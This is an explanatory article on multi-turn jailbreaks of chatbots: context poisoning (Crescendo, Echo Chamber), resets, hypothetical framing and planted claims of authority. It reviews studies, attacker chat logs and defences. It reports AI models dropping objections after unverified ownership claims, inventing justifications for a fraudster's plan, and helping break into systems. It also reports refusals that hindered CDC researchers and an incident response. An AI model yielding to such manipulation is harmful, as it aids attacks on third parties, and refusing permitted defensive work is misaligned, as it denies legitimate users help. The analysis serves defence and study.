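# Multi-turn manipulation of chatbots: context poisoning, conversation resets and hypothetical framing

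## How a chatbot reads a conversation, and why several messages differ from one

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Nearly every current one runs on a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The companies that build these models also train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. Some people try to get around these refusals, and researchers call the methods they use jailbreaks. Some jailbreaks consist of one carefully worded message. A multi-turn attack is an attempt to get a harmful answer through a sequence of messages, and it sometimes works on models that refuse the same request when it is sent alone.

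### What the model receives

Between one reply and the next, the model itself retains nothing of the conversation. Each time the user sends a message, the software around the model gathers what both sides have written so far, puts the new message at the end and passes the whole text to the model. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, write this as

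r_t = M(q_t | H_(t-1))

Here M is the model, q_t is the user's message number t, and r_t is the reply to it. H_(t-1) is the conversation history, the earlier messages and replies that the model reads again before each new reply. The history is empty at message 1 and grows by one pair, q_t and r_t, after every exchange. At message 20 it holds nineteen messages from the user and nineteen replies, so half of its entries are the model's own output. If reply 7 gave away a little too much, nothing in the history marks it as a mistake, and reply 8 depends on it like the rest of the text.

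According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the company's service for its Claude models stores nothing between requests by default, so the programmer sends the full history each time. A trial feature lets the service hold a conversation, but the conversation expires five minutes after the last request. Programmers may write Claude's earlier replies in the history themselves. Models after the Claude 4.5 generation reject a request that ends with a half-written reply for the model to continue, but invented replies are still allowed earlier in the history. The model may therefore be continuing a conversation that never took place.

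Each entry has a label for its role. A system message holds standing instructions from the company or from the developer who built the application. User messages come from the person typing, and assistant messages are the model's replies. The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company's models should behave, ranks these roles. Fixed rules that no message can override come first, followed by OpenAI's system messages, the developer's instructions and the user's. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one, or the later one if they rank equally. Assistant messages have no authority. Under the spec, the model should not let lower-ranking content, including its own previous messages, change how it interprets the higher principles.

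A model that followed this perfectly would be hard to manipulate through conversation alone, but OpenAI describes the document as a target that its models do not yet fully meet. The labels reach the model in the same stream of text as everything else, so the model has to learn in training to give a user's remark less weight than a developer's rule.

A model can also use only a limited amount of text at one time. This limit is called the context window and is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When a ChatGPT conversation outgrows the window, OpenAI shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain. An early instruction or refusal can be lost this way. Attacks of a few short messages never come near the limit, so truncation cannot explain why they succeed.

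### Refusal training and filters

Refusal training changes the model itself. After general training on text, the company shows the model harmful requests paired with suitable replies, or rewards it for replies that human or automated raters prefer, until it usually declines or gives a partial answer without the dangerous detail. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, point out that most of this training uses short, single prompts and feedback on isolated replies. It therefore prepares the model much better to refuse at message 1 than at message 30, after an hour of friendly discussion.

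Many companies add classifiers, separate programs (often smaller language models) that label text as acceptable or not. An input classifier checks the user's message before the model answers it, and an output classifier checks the reply before the user sees it. A test of a commercial chatbot therefore measures the model and its filters together, as Zhang and colleagues caution about their own results for commercial models. The filters tend to have the same weakness as the model's training. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports that most safety mechanisms score each message and its reply in isolation and let the conversation continue as long as no single exchange breaks the rules.

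Suppose a public library runs a chatbot that can look up loans, and its system message forbids it to reveal borrowers' names. A user asks about a certain book and learns over four messages that its borrower is a teacher, lives near the harbour, borrows mostly Norwegian crime novels and has a son in the school orchestra. A filter that checks each reply for names finds none, but the four replies together may well identify the borrower.

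### What an attacker can do with the extra messages

Zhang and colleagues note that the attacker does not need every reply to be harmful. Early messages may only establish a setting or obtain related information, and the attacker's real aim becomes visible late in the conversation. The library example can illustrate the main techniques.

Context poisoning means placing material in the conversation history that makes a later harmful answer more likely. For example, a user might have the chatbot describe the sort of reader who would borrow a particular book, then ask it to name the person it described. The final request is short and relies on text that the chatbot produced. A claim of authority, meaning an unverified statement that the user has permission, a role or a credential, can have a similar effect. A user might say early on that she is the head librarian, which the chatbot cannot check.

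A reset removes or replaces some or all of the conversation history, through a retry, a rollback to an earlier point, an altered record or a new chat. Suppose a library's chatbot has declined to name a borrower. If the user deletes that exchange and asks again, the model receives a history that contains no refusal. Because replies are partly random, even the same question may get a different answer the second time.

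With hypothetical framing, the user asks what someone would say or do in an imagined case, including what the model itself would answer if asked. For example, a user might ask a library's chatbot how the chatbot of a library with no privacy rules would respond to someone who wanted to know who has a particular book. If the imagined response contains the real borrower's name, it still reveals who has the book.

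In the notation above, context poisoning adds entries to H, a reset removes or replaces them, and hypothetical framing mainly changes the wording of q_t. Hypothetical framing can therefore also work in a single message. It belongs with the other two because an attacker can prepare it over several messages or retry it in a new chat until a version succeeds.

### How researchers count failures

The judge is the person or program that decides whether a reply was harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the judge as a function that returns 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 otherwise. They distinguish it from an "oracle", the verdict that a flawless expert would give under a precise definition of harm. Researchers want that verdict but have only the judge's. Some judges are language models with detailed instructions. Others only search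 the reply for phrases such as an apology, and count any reply without them as a success.

The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals, or of attempts, for which a judge finds that the attack obtained the content. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) sets out a common definition, under which a goal counts as a success if the judge finds any one of up to K replies harmful. A rate of 50% on 50 goals then means that 25 goals yielded at least one harmful reply, perhaps out of a hundred tries each, not that half of all replies were harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing rates with different definitions to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

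The safe-response rate is the share of replies at a given point in the conversation that a judge labels safe. If a researcher runs 100 conversations and the judge labels 98 of the tenth replies safe, the safe-response rate at reply 10 is 98%.

K is part of what this literature calls the search budget, the number of messages, retries and restarts an attacker is allowed. Zhang and colleagues held the budget and the judge constant across five attacks and found that this substantially changed which attack performed best.

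### More chances to fail, or a higher chance each time

Long conversations contain more failures than short ones, and there are two quite different reasons why they might. The simpler one is that every reply is another opportunity for something to go wrong. If each reply has the same probability p of being harmful, and the replies are independent of one another, then the probability of at least one harmful reply among n is

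1 - (1 - p)^n

The expression in brackets is the chance that one reply is safe. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n replies are safe, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one is not. With p at 2%, the chance that 50 replies are all safe is 0.98^50, or about 0.36, so about 64% of 50-reply conversations will contain at least one failure. The figure rises from 18% after 10 replies to 87% after 100, even though the model's safe-response rate stays at 98% for each reply.

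Nguyen and colleagues tested something close to this situation. They sent each of 50 harmful requests, unaltered, 100 times to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small, older model from Meta, at an ordinary randomness setting. With one reply per request, none of their three judges had found a success. With 100 replies per request, a judge built on the larger model Qwen3-30B found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests. The figure was 80% with a classifier, 100% with a search for refusal phrases, and about 42% in an informal reading by hand. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text.

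The spread is partly an effect of repetition, because a judge also gets 100 chances to be wrong. A judge that mislabels 1% of harmless replies would flag at least one reply in a harmless set of 100 about 63% of the time. The study covered one model and the authors did not repeat it, so we can infer little about current products from the percentages. If one trusts the stricter judges, I think the study shows fairly convincingly that a single refusal is weak evidence about the next 99 replies.

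The formula is a simplification because it gives every request the same chance of success, p, when some are much more likely to get through than others. Suppose half of a set of requests succeed 4% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 2% per reply, but after 50 tries only about 44% of the requests have succeeded, compared with 64% under the formula. Measurements on many requests also depart from the single-p curve. According to *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts, both for mathematics problems and for jailbreaks. With a single shared p, it would fall roughly exponentially, which is much faster.

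Independence is the more serious problem. It is a reasonable assumption for the same question in a hundred new chats. Within one conversation it cannot be taken for granted, since reply 8 depends on a history that includes reply 7. This opens the way to the other reason for failure in long conversations, a probability p that itself rises as the history grows. A concession might make the next concession likelier. (An early firm refusal might equally make later refusals likelier, in which case the formula would overstate the danger.)

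A count of failed conversations cannot distinguish the two explanations. If p starts at 2% and rises by a tenth of a percentage point with every reply, reaching 6.9% at reply 50, about 90% of conversations will contain a failure. A constant p of 4.5% gives the same result over 50 replies. Distinguishing the two requires the safe-response rate at each point, which falls if p rises and stays level if p is constant.

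*TAF-MED* (2026) examines conversations in which users say they intend to treat themselves medically. An automated judge labelled three replies in each of 4,000 conversations and found at least one unsafe reply in 71.6% of the conversations. The published counts imply that at most 27% of first replies were unsafe, against 63% of second replies. A constant failure rate per reply would not produce that increase. An unsafe reply was not always followed by another, since 495 of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply had a safe third one.

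Still, a rise in unsafe replies from one turn to the next does not show that length caused it. The follow-up questions in *TAF-MED* were of several kinds, and their content evidently mattered a lot. Among conversations that had begun safely, the share of unsafe second replies ranged from 21.5% for questions about pharmacies and obtaining drugs to 79.9% for questions that drew social comparisons. Salmani and Lewis, who tracked the safe-response rate over much longer conversations, acknowledge that the number of messages, the repetition of the harmful request and the number of earlier replies all grew together, so they cannot tell which of these lowered the rate. Separating them would take an experiment that puts the same final message after histories of different length and content.

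## Context poisoning: Crescendo and Echo Chamber

Three researchers at Microsoft ran a small experiment of this kind. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, wanted Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, to write a paragraph containing a particular swearword, and they put the same final request after two different histories. With one related exchange before it, the request had a 17.3% chance of success. With another harmless exchange before that one, the chance was 99.9%. (They estimated these chances from the first word of the reply, because this model tended to open refusals with "I" and agreements with "Sure".)

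Russinovich and colleagues named this attack Crescendo. The user starts with a general question related to the forbidden subject and approaches it in small steps, each building on what the model has just written. The researchers compare this to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, in which people who have agreed to a small favour become more willing to grant a larger one.

Echo Chamber, which the Barcelona security company NeuralTrust announced in June 2025, is similar to Crescendo. According to SecurityWeek's *New AI Jailbreak Bypasses Guardrails With Ease*, a Crescendo user asks questions that lead the model towards the forbidden answer, while an Echo Chamber user plants acceptable-looking hints and never states the goal. The model connects the hints, so the harmful idea first appears in its reply, and the user only has to refer back to it.

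### How much the model's own words matter

The inventors of both attacks say that the attacks exploit the model's tendency to treat its earlier replies as settled and build on them. The swearword experiment gives this some support. After the same two exchanges, a final request that pointed back to the model's last reply had a 99.9% chance of success, while one that named the word had less than 1%. But because the history was the same in both cases, the comparison mainly shows that naming the word makes the request much less likely to succeed. It doesn't show whether the same history would have worked as well if the user had written all of it.

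Russinovich and colleagues also gave the model its own last reply one sentence at a time. The chance of compliance generally rose with each added sentence, except for one acknowledging that the word was controversial. It still reached 100% after the researchers removed the most influential sentence. A caution in the model's own reply may therefore make the attack less likely to succeed.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating authorship from content. They took five successful Crescendo conversations and examined the internal state of Llama 3 8B, a small model, as it processed the final harmful reply. They trained a classifier to read that state using harmful and harmless single exchanges, and it was more than 99% accurate on unseen single exchanges. They kept the harmful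 reply fixed and varied how much of the earlier conversation preceded it. As the history grew, the classifier tended to label less of the reply as harmful, and the sharpest fall usually came with the first added exchange.

Next, the researchers put the whole history into a single user message, which removed the labels showing which parts the model had written. The results were nearly identical, so the model apparently gave its own messages no more weight than the same text from a user. When the researchers instead hid the content of the model's earlier replies, the final reply looked more harmful in some conversations. It changed much less in others, where they suspect the user's messages had most of the influence.

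In these five conversations, the content of the history mattered more than who it was attributed to, so the idea that a model trusts its own words is only partly right. The model's replies still help an attacker because they supply material that the attacker may be unable to write and would otherwise have to send past an input filter. The researchers also caution that their classifier may have detected some difference other than harmfulness.

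Their study included a version of the model with circuit breakers, extra training that disrupts the model's internal state when it begins to produce harmful text. In earlier work, this method had cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-message attacks to 3.8%. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran 20 automated Crescendo attacks for each of ten goals, allowing up to ten turns and ten withdrawn messages per attack. A language model judged 54.2% of the attacks successful, compared with 64.2% for the version without circuit breakers. The researchers carried out the five conversations for the closer study by hand because such automated judgments did not always match their own definition of success.

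### The announcement of June 2025

NeuralTrust's *Echo Chamber* (2025) gives results for three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano) and two Google models (Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.5 Flash), all since superseded by newer models. The company reported success rates above 90% for sexism, violence, hate speech and pornography, about 80% for misinformation and self-harm, and above 40% for profanity and illegal activity. Most of the successful attacks took one to three turns.

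NeuralTrust describes its test inconsistently. Ten attempts with each of two sets of hints in eight categories makes 160 attempts per model, but NeuralTrust gives the total as 200. It also refers to two models in one place and names five in another. It did not publish separate rates for each model, compare the results with another attack, or say who or what judged the replies. A reply counted as a success if it contained "harmful, restricted, or policy-violating content" and no refusal or safety warning. NeuralTrust acknowledges that some ambiguous or incomplete replies produced false positives.

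Such a broad definition makes success easier in some categories than in others. NeuralTrust adapted its categories from Microsoft's Crescendo tests, in which the violence task was a story about a fight where one man cuts another with a knife. Plenty of crime novels contain worse. A judge who asks whether the story breaks a company's policy may count it as harmful, while a judge who asks whether it would help anyone hurt somebody probably will not. With instructions for illegal activity the two questions are closer together, and there the reported rate was much lower. (The rate for profanity was low too, so this cannot be the whole explanation.)

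NeuralTrust (2025) is an AI security company, and its engineers found the attack while stress-testing the company's own security platform. The company benefits commercially from alarming figures. The same could be said of Microsoft, which sells content filters, but Microsoft's researchers published their design in much more detail.

### What the later paper measured

In NeuralTrust's fuller account, *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* (November 2025), Alobaid, Jordà Roca and colleagues tested seven models on twelve goals from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Three goals each involved violence, hacking, fraud and misinformation. All seven models refused the goals when asked directly.

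Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the attack messages and judged the replies, and it was also one of the seven targets. A second judge compared each reply with written descriptions of success and failure for the attack's goal, and the researchers reviewed the strongest results by hand. They released their code and data, which the announcement had not offered, but did not state the maximum number of messages or restarts.

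Echo Chamber succeeded 45.0% of the time, Crescendo 28.6%, and DAN ("Do Anything Now"), an older single-message jailbreak, 9.5%. The published percentages correspond to the following counts:

| Target model | Echo Chamber | Crescendo | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8 of 11 | 4 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 of 11 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
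| GPT-4.1 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 11 | 4 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 11 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All | 36 of 80 | 24 of 84 | 8 of 84 |

The counts imply that each model and goal had a single outcome, and that four of Echo Chamber's outcomes are missing. Even if all four were failures, its overall success rate would be 43%, so the missing outcomes do not explain its lead over Crescendo.

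The two newest OpenAI models in the test were both smaller versions of GPT-5. Echo Chamber succeeded against them in 4 of 23 trials, compared with 12 of 23 against the two GPT-4.1 models. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The rates for individual models are very imprecise, though. Two successes in twelve trials, for example, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 48%. There is no sign that Echo Chamber works better than Crescendo on the GPT-5 models.

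The announcement and the paper share two category names, violence and misinformation. The success rate for violence was above 90% in the announcement and 55% in the paper, while the rate for misinformation was about 80% and 25%, respectively. The lower rates don't refute the earlier figures, because the goals, the judging and most of the models were different. They do mean that "over 90%" should not be quoted as the attack's general success rate.

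Even within a category, results depended heavily on the goal. Echo Chamber succeeded against all seven models on one of the three violence goals, but against only one model on another. Two of the fraud goals were requests for instruction in identity theft, worded slightly differently. Crescendo succeeded against two models on the first and six on the second. If a small change of wording (or luck) can move a score that far, an average over three goals is weak evidence about the category as a whole.

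SC Media asked NeuralTrust in June 2025 whether Echo Chamber could produce phishing messages or malware but got no response, according to its article *AI jailbreak method tricks LLMs into poisoning their own context*. In the paper, all three attacks failed at the one malware goal on every model.

Crescendo's first results were far higher than 28.6%. In 2024 Russinovich and colleagues automated the attack, using GPT-4 to write the messages and judge the replies. They ran it ten times on each of 50 AdvBench goals, with up to ten rounds per run. At least one run succeeded for 49 of the goals against GPT-4 and for all 50 against Google's Gemini Pro. The average success rates per run were lower, at 56.2% and 82.6% respectively. *The Echo Chamber Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreak* appears to count one outcome per goal, so these averages are the better comparison, though they come from older models and a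 different judge.

Alobaid and colleagues also attacked five models by hand, with three goals and at most four attempts at each. They succeeded in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and goal. They distinguish Echo Chamber from attacks that rely on aggressive backtracking, yet in most of these attempts they edited and resubmitted messages that the model had refused. Some of the success may therefore be due to the retries rather than context poisoning.

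Other demonstrations combined Echo Chamber with a second technique. In July 2025, two days after xAI released Grok 4, NeuralTrust attacked the model with Echo Chamber and Crescendo together and reported success rates of 67%, 50% and 30% on three goals concerning an incendiary device, a drug and a toxin. The OECD's *Researchers Bypass GPT-5 Safety with Echo Chamber Jailbreak* (2025), an entry in its AI incident register, describes a NeuralTrust demonstration against GPT-5 that added storytelling. These cases show that newer models could fail, but not how much Echo Chamber contributed. The evidence that Crescendo remains effective depends less on one company, since Zhang and colleagues built an attack partly from Crescendo's components that outperformed the attacks it drew on in 19 of 21 models.

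### What a filter misses and what it can still catch

If the library's chatbot has described a typical borrower and the user asks for more about "that person", a filter that checks only the new message will find nothing to flag, because the phrase refers to someone described in the previous reply.

Microsoft ran into this problem in 2024 while protecting its own products, including the Copilot assistants, against Crescendo. Each message was harmless when read separately, keywords did not help detect the attack, and each request went only slightly beyond the model's last reply. Microsoft found that giving its unchanged detectors the earlier conversation as well "significantly reduced" the attack's effectiveness, though it did not publish a figure.

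Adding a reminder about safe behaviour to every user message was less effective. Russinovich and colleagues tested two defences of this type on GPT-4. Both lowered Crescendo's success on some of the harder tasks but made little difference to others, including political misinformation.

Filters on the model's output have an advantage against both attacks because the attacker eventually needs a reply that contains the harmful content, however innocent the user's messages look. In the 2024 manual tests, Gemini Pro produced forbidden content for two of the ten tasks, a drug recipe and a sex scene, but a filter in Google's chat service intervened after the model had written it. The researchers confirmed this by repeating the attack through Google's API, without the chat service's filters. Moderation also caused the only failed attack in NeuralTrust's manual tests, an attempt to get bomb-making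 instructions from GPT-4.1.

An output filter may work better if it doesn't see the conversation. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the model's internal representation of the same harmful reply usually appeared more harmful when less history preceded it. They did not test a separate filter, but one that reads only the reply would at least not be exposed to the history that made the reply seem acceptable to the model.

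In *Crescendo*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) wrote that they knew of no defence against multi-turn jailbreaks other than output filters. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier claim that filters that read the whole conversation weaken the attack, although Microsoft did not claim that they stop it. Output filters can also fail. An article full of false claims about vaccines can look much like an ordinary opinion piece, and disguised spelling can hide forbidden words. A filter that checks one reply at a time will also miss an answer spread over several harmless-looking replies, such as the four that together identified the library's borrower.

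## Planted claims of authority: what attackers' own chat logs show

Crescendo and Echo Chamber take some planning, but many attackers seem to manage with a single sentence. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) and five colleagues at Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, analysed what hackers and fraudsters had typed to AI models while writing malware, breaking into servers and running scams. Most of the time, the user simply claimed to be allowed to do the work, and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated tricks in the logs.

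### Where the logs came from

Coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep records of the user's prompts on the computer where they run. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the attackers accidentally exposed these records online through lapses in their own security. Some were writing malicious software and others were expanding an existing criminal business. A third group was looking for security flaws, often to earn bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report such flaws.

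Biasini describes the collection as "significant" but does not say how many conversations or people it includes. One operator left 64 sessions, another left five, and a third left only two. In those two sessions, the assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions, mostly commands typed into a computer. For a fourth operator, Talos recovered no conversation, only the instruction files written for the AI and the resulting tools and output.

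"Most of the time" is an analyst's impression, and nobody can turn it into an attack success rate because Biasini did not publish a count of claims or refusals. In most of the cases, he refers to "AI" without naming the model or version. The attackers had no fixed search budget, and the analysts who read the logs judged the results.

The way Talos obtained the logs also limits what they can show. Attackers who protect their files are missing, and they may use subtler methods. Someone who met a refusal, gave up and closed the program would have left little to find. There is also no comparison group. To measure the effect of a claim, a researcher would have to send the same request without it, and some of these models might have complied anyway. (Cisco sells security products, so it has some commercial interest in the conclusion that companies shouldn't rely on a model's own safeguards.)

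### What the attackers claimed

Attackers most often claimed to own the system they were attacking, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*, a summary of the Talos findings. Many models required no further evidence.

The clearest example of a claim changing a model's answer comes from a bulk-mail operation. The operator had tens of millions of old email addresses and planned to find out which still worked by sending each one a message disguised as a privacy-policy update from a website called Tubely. He asked the model whether this was legal. The model replied that cleaning up a company's own mailing list was different from writing to other people's customers, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". When the operator disputed its reading of the law, the model conceded part of his argument but kept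 its main objection.

He then said that the people on the list were former Tubely users. The model reversed its position and concluded that "the ethical question evaporates". It also made up an innocent explanation for why some of the files carried the names of unrelated companies. The operator had not offered this explanation, and his own descriptions of the files contradicted it. Talos found public complaints from 2009 to 2011 that Tubely had copied its users' address books and sent invitations to people who had never signed up.

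This is almost a before-and-after comparison, since the project stayed the same and the objection disappeared after the claim. But the operator had already argued for several messages, so persistence may have contributed.

Another operator, who spoke Chinese, repeatedly described the work as a capture-the-flag contest, in which participants break into systems the organisers set up for the purpose. The targets seemed to be real services, including live surveillance cameras. The assistant found recordings that anyone could open without an account and built tools to play and save them.

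Models sometimes resisted. When an apparently inexperienced user asked for a test of a company's infrastructure, the model replied that doing this without authorisation would break American computer crime law. It asked for a link to a bug-bounty programme or a written description of the permitted work. In some of these conversations, repeating that the work was for a bug bounty was enough to get the model to continue.

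The model was similarly inconsistent across the 64 sessions from an operator who wrote in Brazilian Portuguese. It refused to run an exploit against a live website, asking for written authorisation, and declined to create a fake personnel form for collecting passwords. In other conversations, the operator briefly claimed to own a site or server, and the model then helped attack it.

Refusals did not always stop the attack, though they could slow it down. One model supplied the basic parts of a tool for flooding websites with traffic before it objected. A Spanish-speaking operator spent a long time trying to persuade another model to probe an app, then switched to one without safety training, which did the work.

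Some attackers avoided the need for a claim of authority by dividing the work. Hephaestus, a toolkit for breaking into systems without human supervision, used more than a dozen AI agents (models that can take actions on a computer) and 15 written procedures, each covering one stage of an attack. No agent had the whole objective, and the agents' instructions favoured neutral wording. Talos found little or no sign that the models objected, although the operators compromised a series of systems, mainly in Southeast Asia. A claim of authority gives an innocent explanation for a suspicious request, and when the work is divided this way, few requests look suspicious enough to need one. Other attackers opened a new session partway through a task, which has a similar effect.

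### Why a claim lasts

By reply 20, the model has read a claim made in message 3 eighteen times, and nothing has happened in between to confirm it.

A planted claim of authority mainly affects the requests that follow it. A request to try common passwords on a login page describes an attack if the page belongs to a stranger and a routine check if it belongs to the user. The wording can be identical, so a filter that reads only the request can't distinguish the two. A filter that reads the whole conversation also processes the claim, and may treat it as true, just as the model did. In Crescendo, by contrast, the earlier messages help a filter by showing where the conversation is heading.

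The model's reply may then strengthen the claim. After the exchange about Tubely, the history contained the operator's statement and the model's agreement, with an extra justification. If Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding about Crescendo applies here, the justification matters because it adds supporting text, regardless of who wrote it.

A claim about one system may also carry over to another. The Portuguese-speaking operator acknowledged that a shared server did not belong to the target of the test, but the sessions later included password attacks on that server's services. The logs don't show why the model agreed, but an earlier claim that the test is legitimate could easily make the next target seem legitimate too.

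Normally a claim disappears when the user starts a new chat. One fraud operator, probably a Russian speaker, avoided this by writing it into persistent memory, text that the software saves and supplies to the model in later sessions before the user types anything. The entry described the user as a penetration tester, someone organisations pay to break into their systems and find weaknesses, and stated that every target already had approval. Biasini considers this more durable than arguing with the model each time. It may also be easier to detect, because the claim stays in a known place where a provider could check it.

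### The same claim in an espionage campaign

Anthropic had described a similar deception in November 2025, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions.

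The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing. They also split the attack into technical tasks that looked routine on their own. Anthropic did not publish the conversations, so outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from the claimed role and how much from splitting up the attack.

Anthropic could see activity on its own service, while Talos had the files that attackers left on their machines. Both found people presenting an attack as authorised security work, so the pattern is less likely to be an accident of the Talos sample. Anthropic could also look across many conversations, and it reported that the sustained activity eventually exposed the campaign, although the role-play had worked on Claude for long enough to get the attacks started.

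### Ranking instructions by source

The main defense against planted claims of authority is to rank messages by sender, as OpenAI's *Model Spec* does. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) developed a way to train models to follow such a ranking. They created examples that taught the model to follow lower-ranking messages that fitted the higher-ranking instructions, and to respond as if it had never seen those that conflicted with them. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo was more resistant to several kinds of attack, including jailbreaks that the training had not covered, but it also refused some harmless requests.

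A user who claims to be a developer is still writing a user message, so the claim cannot raise the user's privileges. If a user tells a library's chatbot that she is the head librarian, it should still refuse to name a borrower, because her message ranks below the library's rule. The chatbot doesn't have to decide whether she is telling the truth, which is a strength of this approach.

This works because the library's rule has no exceptions. Suppose the system message permits the chatbot to give names to library staff. The user's statement then no longer conflicts with the rule. It supplies a fact that the rule depends on, and the chatbot has to decide whether to accept it. The hierarchy can determine which of two conflicting instructions wins, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a statement is true.

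Permission in cybersecurity usually has this second form. A server's owner may hire someone to attack it, but the same attack is a crime without the owner's consent. A model that refused all such work would be useless to professional security testers. Most of the claims in the Talos logs and the GTG-1002 campaign were of this kind. The users said they owned the target, had permission or worked in security, and they didn't need to pose as the chatbot's developer.

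A library could solve the problem by having staff log in. Its software would then record in the chatbot's system message whether the current user is a member of staff. The user cannot write to that message, and because it ranks above the user's own messages, a false claim in the chat would not override it.

### Honest people say the same thing

In the absence of such a source, a model can treat the claim as evidence. How much a claim is worth depends on who tends to make it:

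odds that the user is honest after the claim = odds before the claim × (share of honest users who make it ÷ share of attackers who make it)

Suppose 99 honest users ask for a security test for every attacker who does. If everyone in both groups claims permission, the odds that a user is honest stay at 99 to 1, so the claim is not evidence either way. If 90% of attackers claim permission but only 60% of honest users think to mention it, the odds fall to 66 to 1, and the claim counts slightly against the user. But a model that refused everyone who made the claim would still turn away 66 honest users for each attacker. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the attacker could do with the answer. Refusal would be easier to justify for help with a biological weapon than for a scan of a small website.

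Biasini and his colleagues had trouble telling the groups apart even with the logs, and a model that has to decide at message 3 has less evidence than they did. The Portuguese-speaking operator kept test spreadsheets and had a report attributed to a security company, which suggests real consultancy work, but the same operator also attacked a server outside the target. The analysts acknowledge that some users may have been working for a client and others may have invented the client to persuade the model.

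A detailed claim of permission can help more than a bare one because it gives the model limits to enforce. One apparently legitimate researcher gave the model a file listing the hosts it could test, the domains it had to leave alone, the types of flaw the bounty programme excluded and the rewards for the rest. The work produced more than 40 findings. With a file like this, the model can refuse a request about a forbidden domain. But an attacker could forge the file, and even a genuine bounty programme proves only that a company accepts reports, not that it has approved everything the user wants to do.

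Another option is to help only with actions that would do little damage if the claim were false. In one of the logs, a model agreed to confirm weaknesses by reading data but refused to change anything on a company's live systems, whatever the user said about a bug bounty. This policy denies honest testers some help, but less than a complete refusal would.

### The cost of disbelief

Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. Digital Trends attributes the account to a Wall Street Journal investigation. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) also draws on the Journal, so the two articles do not independently confirm each other.

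The case is a good example of how a safeguard can hinder researchers, though Claude may not have disbelieved anything they said. Digital Trends does not report whether the researchers told Claude where they worked, or how much the restriction delayed them. Claude might have rejected a true statement about their role, or a filter might have reacted to the subject regardless of what they said. Only the first would show that the model was too sceptical of users' claims, but the second would still be a reason to give such researchers another way to prove who they are.

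A comparable cybersecurity case occurred in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, suffered a break-in. According to Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*, Hugging Face's main cloud-based model refused to analyse the forensic data, which delayed the company's response. Records of a break-in are likely to contain the attacker's commands, so a safeguard could easily mistake an investigation for an attack.

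In one Talos account, safeguards are too easy to get past, and in the other they are too strict. These can both be true if a safeguard reacts mainly to how a request looks, because it would then let through an attacker with a plausible story and block a defender with alarming files. Making the safeguard stricter would stop more attackers but also block more defenders. Biasini recognised this difficulty when he told Axios that he had hoped for more protection but that the models also have to support people who do this work professionally.

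### Establishing authority outside the chat

In a verified-access programme, the provider checks a person's identity or employer outside the conversation and records the result with the account. It can then relax some restrictions for that account without the user having to persuade the model. OpenAI introduced one such programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity, and organisations can request access for their teams. A similar programme for biology could let a public health agency get access before an outbreak, so that its staff wouldn't have to persuade a chatbot during one.

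It is easier to verify who someone is than what they are allowed to do. A verified penetration tester can still attack a server whose owner never hired him. Knowing a user's identity lets the provider ban or report him, which may discourage some misuse, but the provider must check separately whether he has permission to test a particular target.

Some of the attackers in the Talos research appeared to be using companies' compromised AI accounts and access keys, Axios reports. An account with fewer restrictions would be even more attractive to a thief, so a provider that offers verified access has to keep monitoring how people use it.

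Even good information about a user may not reveal their purpose. Anthropic's report of September 2026 described five cases in which people sought Claude's help with work that could have contributed to biological weapons. One involved a grant application for research on making a virus more dangerous. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but Anthropic found that the work would take place at a military facility, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors*. The request also came through a platform that disguised its users' location. Anthropic banned the accounts, and the same people repeatedly tried to reach Claude through services that keep no record of conversations.

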